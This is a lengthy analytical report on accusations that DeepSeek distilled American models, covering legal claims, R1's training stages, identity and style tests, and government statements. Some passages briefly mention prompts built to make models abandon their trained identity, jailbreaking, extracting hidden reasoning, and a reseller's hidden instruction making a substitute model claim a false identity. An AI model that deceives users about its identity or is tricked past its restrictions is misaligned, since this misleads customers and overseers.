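The accusers also think that distillation makes Chinese labs look more capable and efficient than they are, and Anthropic used this as an argument for chip controls. Just Security, an online journal on law and security policy, wrote that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Kratsios said that copied models may match American ones only on selected tests. DeepSeek's V4 did much worse on CAISI's private programming test than on well-known public ones, but preparing a model for the public tests would produce the same pattern without any copying.

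The distillation allegation does not contradict DeepSeek's low stated training costs, although FDD said it did. The computing needed for V3's main training run depended on the size of the model and the amount of text, regardless of who wrote the text. Distillation could have reduced other costs, such as paying people to write examples or finding out which data worked best, but the $5.6 million figure never included those.

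Mahmood argues that the steady seven-month gap between Chinese and American models is a sign of copying, because copying would naturally produce such a regular delay and independent research would be very unlikely to. A lab that learns from a finished model must wait until someone releases it. But Chinese labs also have to wait for published research and good chips, and they can set their goals by what American models have already shown to be possible. Any of these could keep them a few months behind. Mahmood accepts that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI. Toner told the Senate that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up.

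## DeepSeek's denial and the defence of distillation as ordinary practice

DeepSeek denied part of the accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek's defenders also make a broader argument, which does not depend on the denial being true, that distillation is normal in the industry and that American labs built their own models on other people's work without asking.

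### What DeepSeek told Nature's reviewers

DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reports. They acknowledged that the base model had been trained on the web, including whatever AI-written text was already there.

The revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper is more specific about the training data for V3's base model: "we exclusively use plain web pages and e-books, without incorporating any synthetic data", meaning text written by a model. However, the team had noticed that some web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and that the base model might have learned from these indirectly. The team said it "did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" in the cooldown phase, the last part of base training, when developers often use their best data.

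These statements are consistent if "synthetic data" means text that DeepSeek itself generated with a model. By late 2024 people had posted many ChatGPT answers online, and a company that trains on trillions of tokens of web text can hardly avoid them all.

The revised paper also explains where R1's first reasoning examples came from. The January version, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, listed "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers" among the approaches the team had explored, without naming the models. According to the revised version, R1-Zero wrote the reasoning, and the team kept answers that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The paper does not name that model, but it does name DeepSeek's own V3 as the model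 used for a similar task, polishing the text.

Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that the denial was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That seems fair, though a publication provides limited evidence. The reviewers could judge whether the method was plausible, but DeepSeek did not publish the training data. Stanford CRFM, a centre that scores AI companies on openness, gave DeepSeek no points on any of its first ten questions, about where the data came from and who produced it.

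### What the denial leaves out

Answers from OpenAI's models on the web may have helped R1 more than the word "indirectly" suggests. In reinforcement learning, a model that gets all 16 attempts at a question wrong receives the same reward for each, so it learns nothing from them. R1's training therefore needed a base model that sometimes found the right answer. DeepSeek's team thought V3's base model could do this because its training data contained a lot of mathematics and code with worked reasoning. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* notes that some of this data may have come from OpenAI's or other companies' models. But any developer that trains on the recent web gets the same benefit.

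The denial about reasoning examples also mentions only OpenAI. It does not explicitly rule out the use of Claude or Gemini, although R1-Zero's role in writing the examples makes that less likely.

DeepSeek's account of its training data has a larger gap for other tasks. For these, R1 reused some of V3's fine-tuning examples, and the R1 paper does not say where those examples came from. The V3 technical report says that an older DeepSeek model, V2.5, wrote the replies for tasks such as creative writing and simple questions, and that people checked them. This leaves open what V2.5 had learned from. The gap matters because the US agencies mostly accused DeepSeek of copying skills of this kind. They could be right about these skills even if DeepSeek is right that it did not copy OpenAI's reasoning.

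In its general disclosure about its models, which Stanford CRFM also quotes, DeepSeek adds that it licenses data from unnamed outside providers. A provider could have used an American model to generate the data it supplied, with or without DeepSeek's knowledge.

The statements to *Nature* also came five months before OpenAI's letter to Congress and Anthropic's report on fraudulent accounts. They concern V3 and R1, and do not show whether DeepSeek deliberately used American models' outputs for V4 or other later models.

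### Distillation as a common technique

Anthropic itself calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). Labs distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, as DeepSeek did with R1. Researchers also train on the output of other developers' models. In 2023, a Stanford team made Alpaca by fine-tuning a Meta model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The team allowed only academic use, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited developing competing models.

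Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Tian Feng, who once ran a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, had made the same point in June, after Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet seen. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in the state newspaper Global Times, report that Tian called the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic, an attempt by American companies to stop others from using methods that helped the whole industry grow. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that Beijing threatened "countermeasures" in September if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models.

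Distillation is a standard technique, and OpenAI and Anthropic object only to competitors using it to copy their models without permission and, in the later accusations, to the use of disguised or false accounts. A lab can distil its own models and still object to this without contradicting itself. The defence works better against OpenAI's first statement in January 2025, which did not mention false accounts.

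### Which laws might apply

Contract law fits the accusation best. OpenAI's terms rule out competing models and forbid users to "programmatically extract data or Output", as quoted in Winston & Strawn's *Is AI Distillation By DeepSeek IP Theft?* (2025). Anthropic's terms also restrict using Claude to build competitors. In *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, Hulse, Newby and colleagues think that unauthorised distillation would probably breach such terms, but they are unsure whether the remedies would help the model's owner much.

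A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, so if DeepSeek got the outputs from a reseller, OpenAI's claim might be against the reseller. Martindale notes that a lab can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than direct collection. Guan's *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* adds that federal copyright law can pre-empt, or override, a state-law contract claim that would protect much the same thing as copyright.

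Anthropic would also have difficulty claiming large damages. It attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $4,500 in total, which DeepSeek may have paid. To recover more, Anthropic would probably have to show how much business it lost because its answers improved DeepSeek's models, and nobody has measured that improvement.

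Copyright law gives OpenAI little basis for a claim over distillation. On 29 January 2025, the day OpenAI made its accusation, the US Copyright Office published a report that said copyright requires a human author and that writing a prompt is not enough to qualify. The office also rejected arguments that the law needed to change because foreign companies were distilling American models, according to Entertainment Law & Finance (2025). Even if copyright protected some of ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI's terms assign its rights in them to the user. Philipp (2026), in *From Prompt to Clone*, concludes that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing law. Patents don't look more promising, since Winston & Strawn think OpenAI is unlikely to have any that cover outputs alone.

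A trade secret claim has to overcome the rule that anyone may study a product and work out how it was made. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026), which is about using AI to take software apart, explains that the law has never required reverse engineering to be difficult or expensive. Reverse engineering becomes a problem only if it involves another legal violation. European law also allows some reverse engineering of lawfully acquired products unless a contract restricts it. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* doubts that answers available to thousands of users can count as secret.

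The labs' best reply is that the secret is what the model has learned, and the answers are only a way to get it. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* compares large-scale distillation to extracting something the owner had chosen not to release. This argument would be more persuasive if someone had tricked a model into revealing its hidden chain of thought. The prompts Anthropic described asked Claude to write plausible reasoning for a finished answer, which is further from taking a secret. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, considers a trade secret claim very unlikely to succeed on the facts the labs have described.

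LawAI takes a possible claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act more seriously. Breaking a website's terms does not generally violate the act, which is the main US anti-hacking law, but using false identities or getting around access limits might. Such a claim fits Anthropic's account of fraudulent accounts and hidden traffic much better than it fits OpenAI's statement of January 2025. The main issue would be how DeepSeek gained access, rather than the training. If a court found the access unlawful, the trade secret claim would also become somewhat stronger, because the copying would have involved another violation.

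No American lab appears to have sued DeepSeek over distillation by early December 2026. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits when it published its accusations in February. The Global Times article says Anthropic was using "litigation" to protect a monopoly, but names no case. The labs have instead closed accounts and asked the US government to act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began sharing information to detect distillation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

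The labs may have good reasons for not suing even if they have evidence. A lawsuit might force them to disclose how they detect distillation, and a judgment would be hard to enforce against a company in China. The law is also unsettled. Sarah Tishler, a trade secrets lawyer, told The New York Times in June 2026 that it was not clear whether distillation was illegal, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. A trade secret suit about jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, might have given some guidance, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits, IIPLA's *Policy Experts Urge Measured Response to Chinese AI Model Distillation Practices* reports.

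### The charge of hypocrisy

Lichtenberg writes that Anthropic got little sympathy online for its February report. Five months earlier, it had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a suit over copies it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. It had also faced a case over scraping Reddit posts. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training on its articles. In December 2025, John Carreyrou and other writers accused six AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, of a "deliberate act of theft", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025).

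OpenAI is defending itself against The New York Times's copyright lawsuit by claiming fair use, which in US law allows some copying without permission. The law firm Winston & Strawn thinks this makes it harder for OpenAI to call DeepSeek's conduct theft of intellectual property. If OpenAI may train on articles that a newspaper paid journalists to write, it needs to explain why DeepSeek may not train on answers from models that OpenAI paid to build.

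The US government has the same problem. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department backed OpenAI in the newspaper case, calling the company's training "exceedingly transformative" and warning that a duty to license everything would make it impossible to train models. About a week later, the three security agencies condemned Chinese distillation in their advisory. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) argues that Washington can't consistently hold both positions.

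The labs reply that learning from published text is different from using false accounts to copy a competitor. Anthropic, for example, calls distillation legitimate in general but illicit in the Chinese campaigns. The point about false accounts is convincing. Anthropic had refused to serve customers in China, and anyone who opens thousands of accounts under false names to get around that refusal is deceiving the company, whatever they do with the answers. The purpose also differs, since a model trained on newspapers can do many things a newspaper can't, whereas a chatbot trained on Claude's answers does much the same job as Claude. However, a publisher whose readers now get their news from ChatGPT could say that it has a direct competitor too.

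The reply does not work for pirated books, because their authors had not put them on the open web. In the case that Anthropic settled, the judge had ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The reply is also weak for websites whose terms forbid scraping. A lab that ignores those terms is doing what it accuses DeepSeek of, though usually without the false accounts. The people who collected Claude's answers probably paid at least some API fees, while the books' authors got nothing until they sued.

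Authors have a stronger legal claim against AI companies than the labs have against DeepSeek. Copyright protects novels, so a company that trains on one without permission needs a defence such as fair use. DeepSeek would not need that defence for copying chatbot answers, because most of them are not protected by copyright. The labs' case is therefore strongest when they allege that DeepSeek broke their terms of service and gained access by deception, and weakest when they call the copied answers stolen property. The labs' own record makes their accusation of theft seem hypocritical, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek's denial is true.

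## What the published evidence of distillation shows

The dispute is mainly about whether DeepSeek's staff collected outputs from American models, whether the company trained V3 and R1 on those outputs, and how much of the two models' ability came from them. The accusers tend to treat evidence of collection as if it also proved that DeepSeek trained on the outputs and that they mattered.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

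Account records can prove that DeepSeek collected outputs, but not how it used them. Anthropic traced accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and OpenAI traced others to DeepSeek employees, so DeepSeek's staff probably collected outputs from both companies' models before February 2026. The public evidence for 2024, when the outputs could still have gone into V3 and R1, is much weaker. It consists only of Microsoft's suspicion about a group that might have had links to DeepSeek, and a later statement by US agencies that a campaign had begun by the end of that year.

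A model's behaviour can show that it learned from text like ChatGPT's. Outsiders can test DeepSeek's models for this because the company published the weights. However, they cannot tell from behaviour alone how the text got into the training data, or whether anyone put it there on purpose.

DeepSeek's description of its training helps in judging how much outputs from other companies' models mattered. If other labs follow the same steps without copying an American model's reasoning and get similar results, DeepSeek could also have trained its model without copying. That would not prove that it did, since a company can leave things out of a paper.

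### R1's training, stage by stage

The table shows R1's scores at the stages described in *DeepSeek-R1*. The tests are the same two as before, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Stage | What the model learned from | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly web text | 15.6% | no score |
| First fine-tuning | a few thousand worked examples | 59.0% | 50.1 |
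| First reinforcement learning | its own answers to reasoning questions | 74.0% | 55.8 |
| Second fine-tuning | 804,745 examples | 78.1% | 62.1 |
| Second reinforcement learning | its own answers, also rewarded for being helpful and harmless | 79.8% | 87.6 |

R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning and still reached 77.9% on AIME. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, about 5.3 million answers in total, and simple programs scored them. This procedure used no other model's reasoning, so R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek did not need to copy reasoning from OpenAI. That evidence depends on DeepSeek having described the run truthfully, but other labs can try the method themselves.

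R1 itself had more stages, and outside outputs could have entered at most of them.

DeepSeek has acknowledged that it trained its base model on web pages that included answers by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not have to collect these answers from OpenAI.

Distillation could have occurred in the first fine-tuning through the unnamed language model that rewrote much of R1-Zero's reasoning. If that model was American, R1 could have picked up its way of writing, but the steps of the argument would still have come mostly from R1-Zero. In a related task, DeepSeek had a model turn R1-Zero's reasoning into a readable solution and instructed it not to add new steps.

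There was less opportunity to use other models' outputs in the first round of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek's model learned from its own attempts. An American model could still have written some of the questions. Anthropic describes writing such questions as one use of distillation, since a lab needs tens of thousands of different tasks for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's paper mentions questions from exams, programming contests and textbooks, bug reports from real software, and some logic puzzles that a program generated.

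About 600,000 of the examples for the second fine-tuning were reasoning problems. DeepSeek had the partly trained R1 answer each one several times and kept only correct answers. Where no program could check an answer, DeepSeek used V3 to compare it with a reference answer. The other 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation, software work and questions about the model itself. Many of them came from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3. The origin of that data is less clear, so it is the part of R1's training where outputs from other companies' models could most easily have entered.

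The last stage of R1's training used two reward models to score answers that a program could not check. DeepSeek trained one to recognise helpful answers, using 66,000 pairs that V3 had judged. It trained the other to recognise unsafe answers, using 106,000 examples written by a model that the paper does not name. R1's AlpacaEval score rose by more than 25 points in this stage, so the quality of the grading mattered a great deal. Anthropic later accused DeepSeek of having Claude grade answers. If DeepSeek was already doing something similar in 2024, it would have helped R1 at this stage without putting any text by Claude in the training data.

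Given R1's training recipe, its skill at mathematics probably did not depend on copied reasoning. Copying is harder to rule out for its general helpfulness and style, which came largely from fine-tuning examples and graders.

### o1's hidden reasoning and the replications

OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied the long reasoning that R1 would have needed to imitate. The mathematics examples in R1's second fine-tuning averaged about 6,100 tokens each, far longer than an ordinary chatbot answer.

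Researchers could still use o1's answers to train other models, even though its chain of thought was hidden. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a paper that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with another OpenAI model and made 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Researchers in China were thus openly distilling o1 two months before R1 came out. DeepSeek could have done the same, but the paper is not evidence that it did.

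Other labs have since tried to reproduce R1's reinforcement learning. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, told *Scientific American* that he could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's examples. But he thought the replication attempts showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without them. He considered it "fairly clear" that pure reinforcement learning could produce very high performance.

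The replications show only that a lab does not need copied reasoning at this stage of training. They do not rule out OpenAI's influence on a model, because its base model may have learned from ChatGPT answers on the web.

### Models that call themselves ChatGPT

Users noticed early on that DeepSeek's models sometimes introduced themselves as ChatGPT, which many people took as a sign of copying. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such copying. They started with 50 prompts designed to make a model drop its trained identity, then used a program to keep the prompts that worked and build new ones from them. A small OpenAI model then judged whether each answer contradicted the facts about the tested model.

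The strict version of the test counts only answers in which a model claims to be another known model or company. V3 scored 0.25 and R1 scored 0.29, meaning that about a quarter of the attempts to elicit such an answer succeeded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave almost no such answers. Lee and colleagues checked samples by hand and agreed with nearly all of the strict judgements on V3.

But many of the prompts named another model or company, which could have suggested the answer. When Lee and colleagues counted only prompts without such names, the scores fell to 0.07 for V3 and 0.05 for R1.

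Their results for other models also show why a false name is poor evidence of deliberate copying. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.288, slightly more than V3, but only 0.082 after Meta's further training. The base versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models scored around 0.2, and the finished versions almost zero.

A model can call itself ChatGPT because ordinary web text contains ChatGPT conversations. A base model trained on that text learns that when someone asks an AI assistant who made it, the answer is often "OpenAI". It has no other information about its own identity, since people wrote those pages before DeepSeek released V3. Developers then correct the model with examples that give the right name. A finished model may therefore call itself ChatGPT because its developer distilled ChatGPT, or because the developer trained it on web text and did little to correct the result.

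A developer can also copy heavily and then remove the false name with a little extra training, so Qwen's scores of nearly zero are weak evidence of where its training data came from. Alibaba researchers have described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models.

DeepSeek had still not fixed the problem by late 2026. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. Tian was studying how to catch resellers that secretly replace an expensive model with a cheap one. He concluded that a model's statements about its identity were useless for this, because a hidden instruction from the reseller made every substitute model claim to be the one the customer had paid for. The 64% might reflect distillation of newer OpenAI models, or training on a web that contained even more ChatGPT text.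 Either way, it suggests that DeepSeek was making little effort to hide the resemblance.

### Writing style

Researchers have also compared DeepSeek's writing style with ChatGPT's, because a model's style is harder to change than the name it gives itself. Copyleaks (2025), a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, trained three classifiers on writing by Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models. A text counted as a match only if all three classifiers agreed on its source. By this standard, 74.2% of R1's texts matched OpenAI's models. Copyleaks called this a possible sign that DeepSeek had relied on OpenAI's models in training, and suggested that DeepSeek might have misled the market.

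Copyleaks reported a false-positive rate of 0.04%, which measures how often the classifiers attribute a text to the wrong source, not how often a model that writes like ChatGPT was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. DeepSeek was also not one of the four sources the classifiers had been trained to recognize, so they might well have labeled its text as whichever of the four it most resembled. Copyleaks' head of data science, Shai Nisan, said the similarity "doesn't definitively prove" that DeepSeek's model was a derivative, according to Windows Central's *Is DeepSeek AI a brand new secondhand ChatGPT*.

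Copyleaks's comparison case casts more doubt on the method. The three classifiers failed to agree on 99.3% of the texts by Microsoft's Phi-4, and Copyleaks said this confirmed that Microsoft had trained the model independently. But *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes GPT-4 as Phi-4's teacher and says that AI-written data was used throughout its training. If the test can miss OpenAI's role in training Phi-4, it can't be relied on to show that another model was trained on OpenAI's output.

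*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study from the month before, provides better evidence. The researchers collected 11,000 answers from each of five chatbots and trained a classifier to tell them apart. When it had to choose between V3 and ChatGPT, the classifier was right 97.2% of the time. This was the lowest accuracy for any pair of the five, but only slightly below the 97.7% for ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. V3 therefore had a recognisable style of its own.

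The researchers then left one model at a time out of the training and had the classifier label that model's answers. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of its answers to ChatGPT. Claude's and Gemini's answers also tended to get that label. A resemblance to ChatGPT is therefore common among chatbots and not peculiar to DeepSeek. When they left out V3, the classifier attributed 76% of V3's answers to Phi-4, the model that Copyleaks thought resembled no other.

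Sun and colleagues also showed that distillation passes on style. They fine-tuned base models from Meta and Google on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. This supports the accusers' reasoning that heavy training on ChatGPT's answers should leave traces. But V3 remained easy to tell from ChatGPT, which is mild evidence that DeepSeek did not build V3's style mainly on raw ChatGPT answers. DeepSeek could still have rewritten the answers before training on them, or used ChatGPT only for grading.

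Lee and colleagues compared the content and structure of answers as well as their style. An AI judge rated each model's answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to GPT-4o's. V3 scored 4.10, compared with 4.24 for an earlier version of GPT-4o, 4.05 for Phi-4, 3.74 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.63 for Llama. V3 was clearly among the more similar models, but similar answers can also come from training on similar web data or from two models solving the same mathematics problem correctly.

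Better evidence would come from text that was never on the open web. An American lab could put rare phrases or harmless errors into its answers to suspicious accounts, then check whether DeepSeek's models reproduce them. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, though the aim was to make the answers less useful for training. No American lab appears to have published such a test of DeepSeek's models.

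### The dates in the September 2026 advisory

The agencies' advisory makes the most direct public claim about training. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "to train their R1 and V3 models". Most of the twelve did not yet exist when R1 came out in January 2025.

| Model on the agencies' list | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
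| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if it means GPT-4.1 mini |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if this means GPT-4.1 nano |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly the "Mini" model could have helped train the original V3 and R1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, so it also falls outside the agencies' period of late 2024 to mid-2025.

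The agencies may also have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept updating both models under the same names. It released V3-0324, a new version of V3, in March 2025 (*Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models*, 2025) and a new R1 at the end of May. V3.1 followed in August and V3.2 in December. DeepSeek could have used Claude 3.7's outputs for the March version of V3 and Gemini 2.5's for the May version of R1. Claude Sonnet 4 came out only six days before that version of R1, so its outputs would more plausibly have gone into V3.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs could have been used only if the "V3 models" include V3.2.

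This is the most charitable reading, and it is plausible, but it would mean that most of the list concerns models DeepSeek released after the panic of January 2025. But the advisory describes R1 as "released in early 2025", which suggests the original version. The agencies' complaint about the $5.6 million figure also concerns the V3 of December 2024, so the figure could not have omitted anything DeepSeek took from Claude 3.7 or GPT-5, which were released later.

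The agencies may have good evidence that DeepSeek was distilling American models throughout 2025. They may also have evidence from late 2024 about GPT-4o, which would fit what Microsoft saw that autumn. But they mixed up the versions or the dates, so their advisory can't settle whether the first V3 and R1 depended on copied data.

### How much 150,000 exchanges could matter

Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek. These may have come too late to be used in training R1, but R1's published figures still help in estimating how much that many exchanges could improve a model.

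If every exchange became one training example, 150,000 of them would equal about 19% of the 804,745 examples in R1's second fine-tuning. They would nearly match the 178,000 or so general examples in that set. Measured in tokens, the share is smaller. R1's examples averaged 5,355 tokens, which gives

$$804{,}745 \times 5{,}355 \approx 4.3 \text{ billion tokens}$$

At 2,000 tokens each, the exchanges with Claude would come to 300 million tokens, or about 7% of that.

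Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. But DeepSeek clearly thought R1's second fine-tuning set was worth making, and that entire set is just 0.03% of the same total.

The first fine-tuning shows the effect of a small set of examples even more clearly. A few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. The base model's training data already included a great deal of mathematics, and the examples trained it to work through a problem at length and check its steps before answering. The resulting model scored twice as high on AlpacaEval as R1-Zero, which had trained on millions of practice answers but no examples of how to write for a reader.

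A lab without an R1-Zero to write such examples could have got a similar start, for very little money, from a few thousand good answers by someone else's model. After training on the examples, the model scored 59.0%, well below the 77.9% that R1-Zero had reached through reinforcement learning alone.

Copying on the scale that Anthropic described could therefore have saved DeepSeek time and noticeably improved its models' answers, especially on tasks that no program can grade. It could not have replaced the base model or most of the reinforcement learning.

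### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI. In November 2026, a US official told Reuters that Washington believed industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, AsiaOne reports. All three sources were anonymous, and both sides have an interest in the answer. They were talking about Chinese models in general, nearly two years after DeepSeek released V3 and R1.

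Some of the disagreement comes from how distillation is defined. The term originally meant training a model to match the probabilities that another model gives to each possible next word. API customers usually get only the finished text, so Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a reply to Anthropic's report, describes today's distillation as training on synthetic data. If the term covers all AI-written training data, almost every lab distils, and the share of training data that counts as distilled looks large. That share is smaller if the term covers only answers that a lab collected from a competitor in breach of the competitor's terms.

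*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, an essay from June 2026, argues that distillation is "far from being the primary driver of progress" for Chinese labs and predicts that losing access to American models would not greatly hamper them. It does call data from leading models a "fantastic" way to give a model its first reasoning skills, because this takes relatively few examples. R1's first fine-tuning supports this point.

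Chinese labs' shortage of chips is one possible reason to think distillation has a larger effect. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of computing power, developed scaling laws, reasoning models and the modern form of language models. It says there is no reason to expect labs with less computing power to find new methods faster. If that is right, Chinese labs keep up mainly by reproducing what others have done. They can do this through distillation or by reading published research and working out the rest, which is how DeepSeek says it made R1 after OpenAI had shown with o1 that reasoning models worked.

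The effect probably also differs between companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would temporarily set back the labs that rely on it, and would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies with their own data. ByteDance has video, for example, and Xiaomi has data from its devices. DeepSeek is closer to the independent labs, though its popular app gives it some data of its own.

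Cutting off access to American models may also matter less over time. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that as open-weight models improve, developers can use them as teachers instead of Claude or GPT. A Chinese lab could then distill another Chinese lab's model, which might itself have been distilled from an American one, and it would be very hard to work out how much of either Chinese model's ability derived from the American one.

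## OpenAI's case for calling DeepSeek state-controlled and barring Chinese models

OpenAI next argued publicly that the Chinese state controlled DeepSeek. It made this claim to the White House on 13 March 2025, six weeks after suggesting that DeepSeek had copied its models, and left distillation out of its case. The 15-page submission (Lehane, 2025), signed by OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, responded to a call for proposals for a national AI action plan. Most of it is about other subjects, such as copyright, state laws and power lines.

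### What OpenAI claimed about DeepSeek

Lehane thought R1 was "at best on par with several US models", but he treated it mainly as a sign that the American lead was small and shrinking.

Lehane then argued that DeepSeek's models were dangerous to build on in critical infrastructure, "as with Huawei", because the Chinese Communist Party could compel the company to manipulate them to cause harm. He also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", and said its users gave up their privacy and security. He wrote that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to comply with demands for user data, and that the company uses this data to train better systems for the Party.

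| Claim about DeepSeek | Support OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| The state subsidises it | none |
| The state controls it | none |
| Chinese law can force it to hand over user data | a mention of Chinese law, with no statute named |
| It uses the data to train systems for the Party | none |
| The Party could make it manipulate its models | the comparison with Huawei |
| Its models explain identity fraud and intellectual property theft more readily | a link in the same passage to a security evaluation by the American company Cisco |

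The Cisco evaluation is the only outside source that Lehane linked in this passage, and a test of a model's answers can't show who controls its developer. He also took the models' readiness to explain such crimes as reflecting the Party's attitude to American intellectual property, but weak safety training is a simpler explanation.

The warning about critical infrastructure needs less proof than the label "state-controlled". Control would mean that officials direct what DeepSeek does. Lehane's warning requires only that they could force it to do something harmful, which he called a "potential". A power company might reasonably avoid a supplier for that reason alone, even if a hedge fund owns the supplier and no official has ever given it instructions. OpenAI made its argument easier to attack by adding claims about subsidy and control without evidence.

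### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers of the AI diffusion framework, the January 2025 export rule, but expand Tier I to include American allies and other countries that committed to "democratic AI principles", with no national caps on computing power. Countries that had let restricted chips reach China would be in Tier II and face stricter conditions. China and a few countries aligned with it would be in Tier III and remain under strict export controls.

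The ban on Chinese models is one item in a list of security requirements for data centres in Tier I countries. Lehane wrote that these requirements "could include" a ban on Chinese equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, and on "models that violate user privacy and create security risks". The list was meant to protect the American intellectual property that such data centres need. The ban could also have applied to some data centres in Tier II countries, because OpenAI suggested letting them import advanced chips if they met the Tier I requirements.

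It is unclear whether OpenAI's proposed ban covers all Chinese models or only those that violate privacy. If it covers only the latter, it would have little effect on DeepSeek. A German company that hosts R1 itself does not obviously violate anyone's privacy, and a rule for data centres in allied countries would not apply to DeepSeek's own servers in China. If it covers all Chinese models, it would mainly affect downloaded copies of R1. The privacy argument does not apply to those copies, though Lehane's concern about manipulated models still could.

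OpenAI was firmer about hardware. Lehane wrote that American policy "should" coordinate global bans on Chinese-aligned AI infrastructure, including Huawei's chips. He also proposed that the government test foreign models for "back doors or malign influence" (hidden ways to make a model misbehave and attempts to influence its users). This proposal best fits his warning about sabotage, because it would produce the evidence the submission lacked. He proposed no specific rule for critical infrastructure and did not ask Washington to stop Americans from using DeepSeek's app or downloading its weights.

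### Reports of a call to ban DeepSeek

Some news outlets reported a broader request. MLex ran the headline *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025), although the summary below it said only that OpenAI was urging the government to consider a ban. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* said the company wanted DeepSeek banned in governments, the military and intelligence services. Lehane did not propose that. TechRadar may have misread another item on his list, which would stop Tier I data centres from working with the military and intelligence services of Tier III countries. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) led with copyright and state AI laws instead, which is closer to the document's own emphasis.

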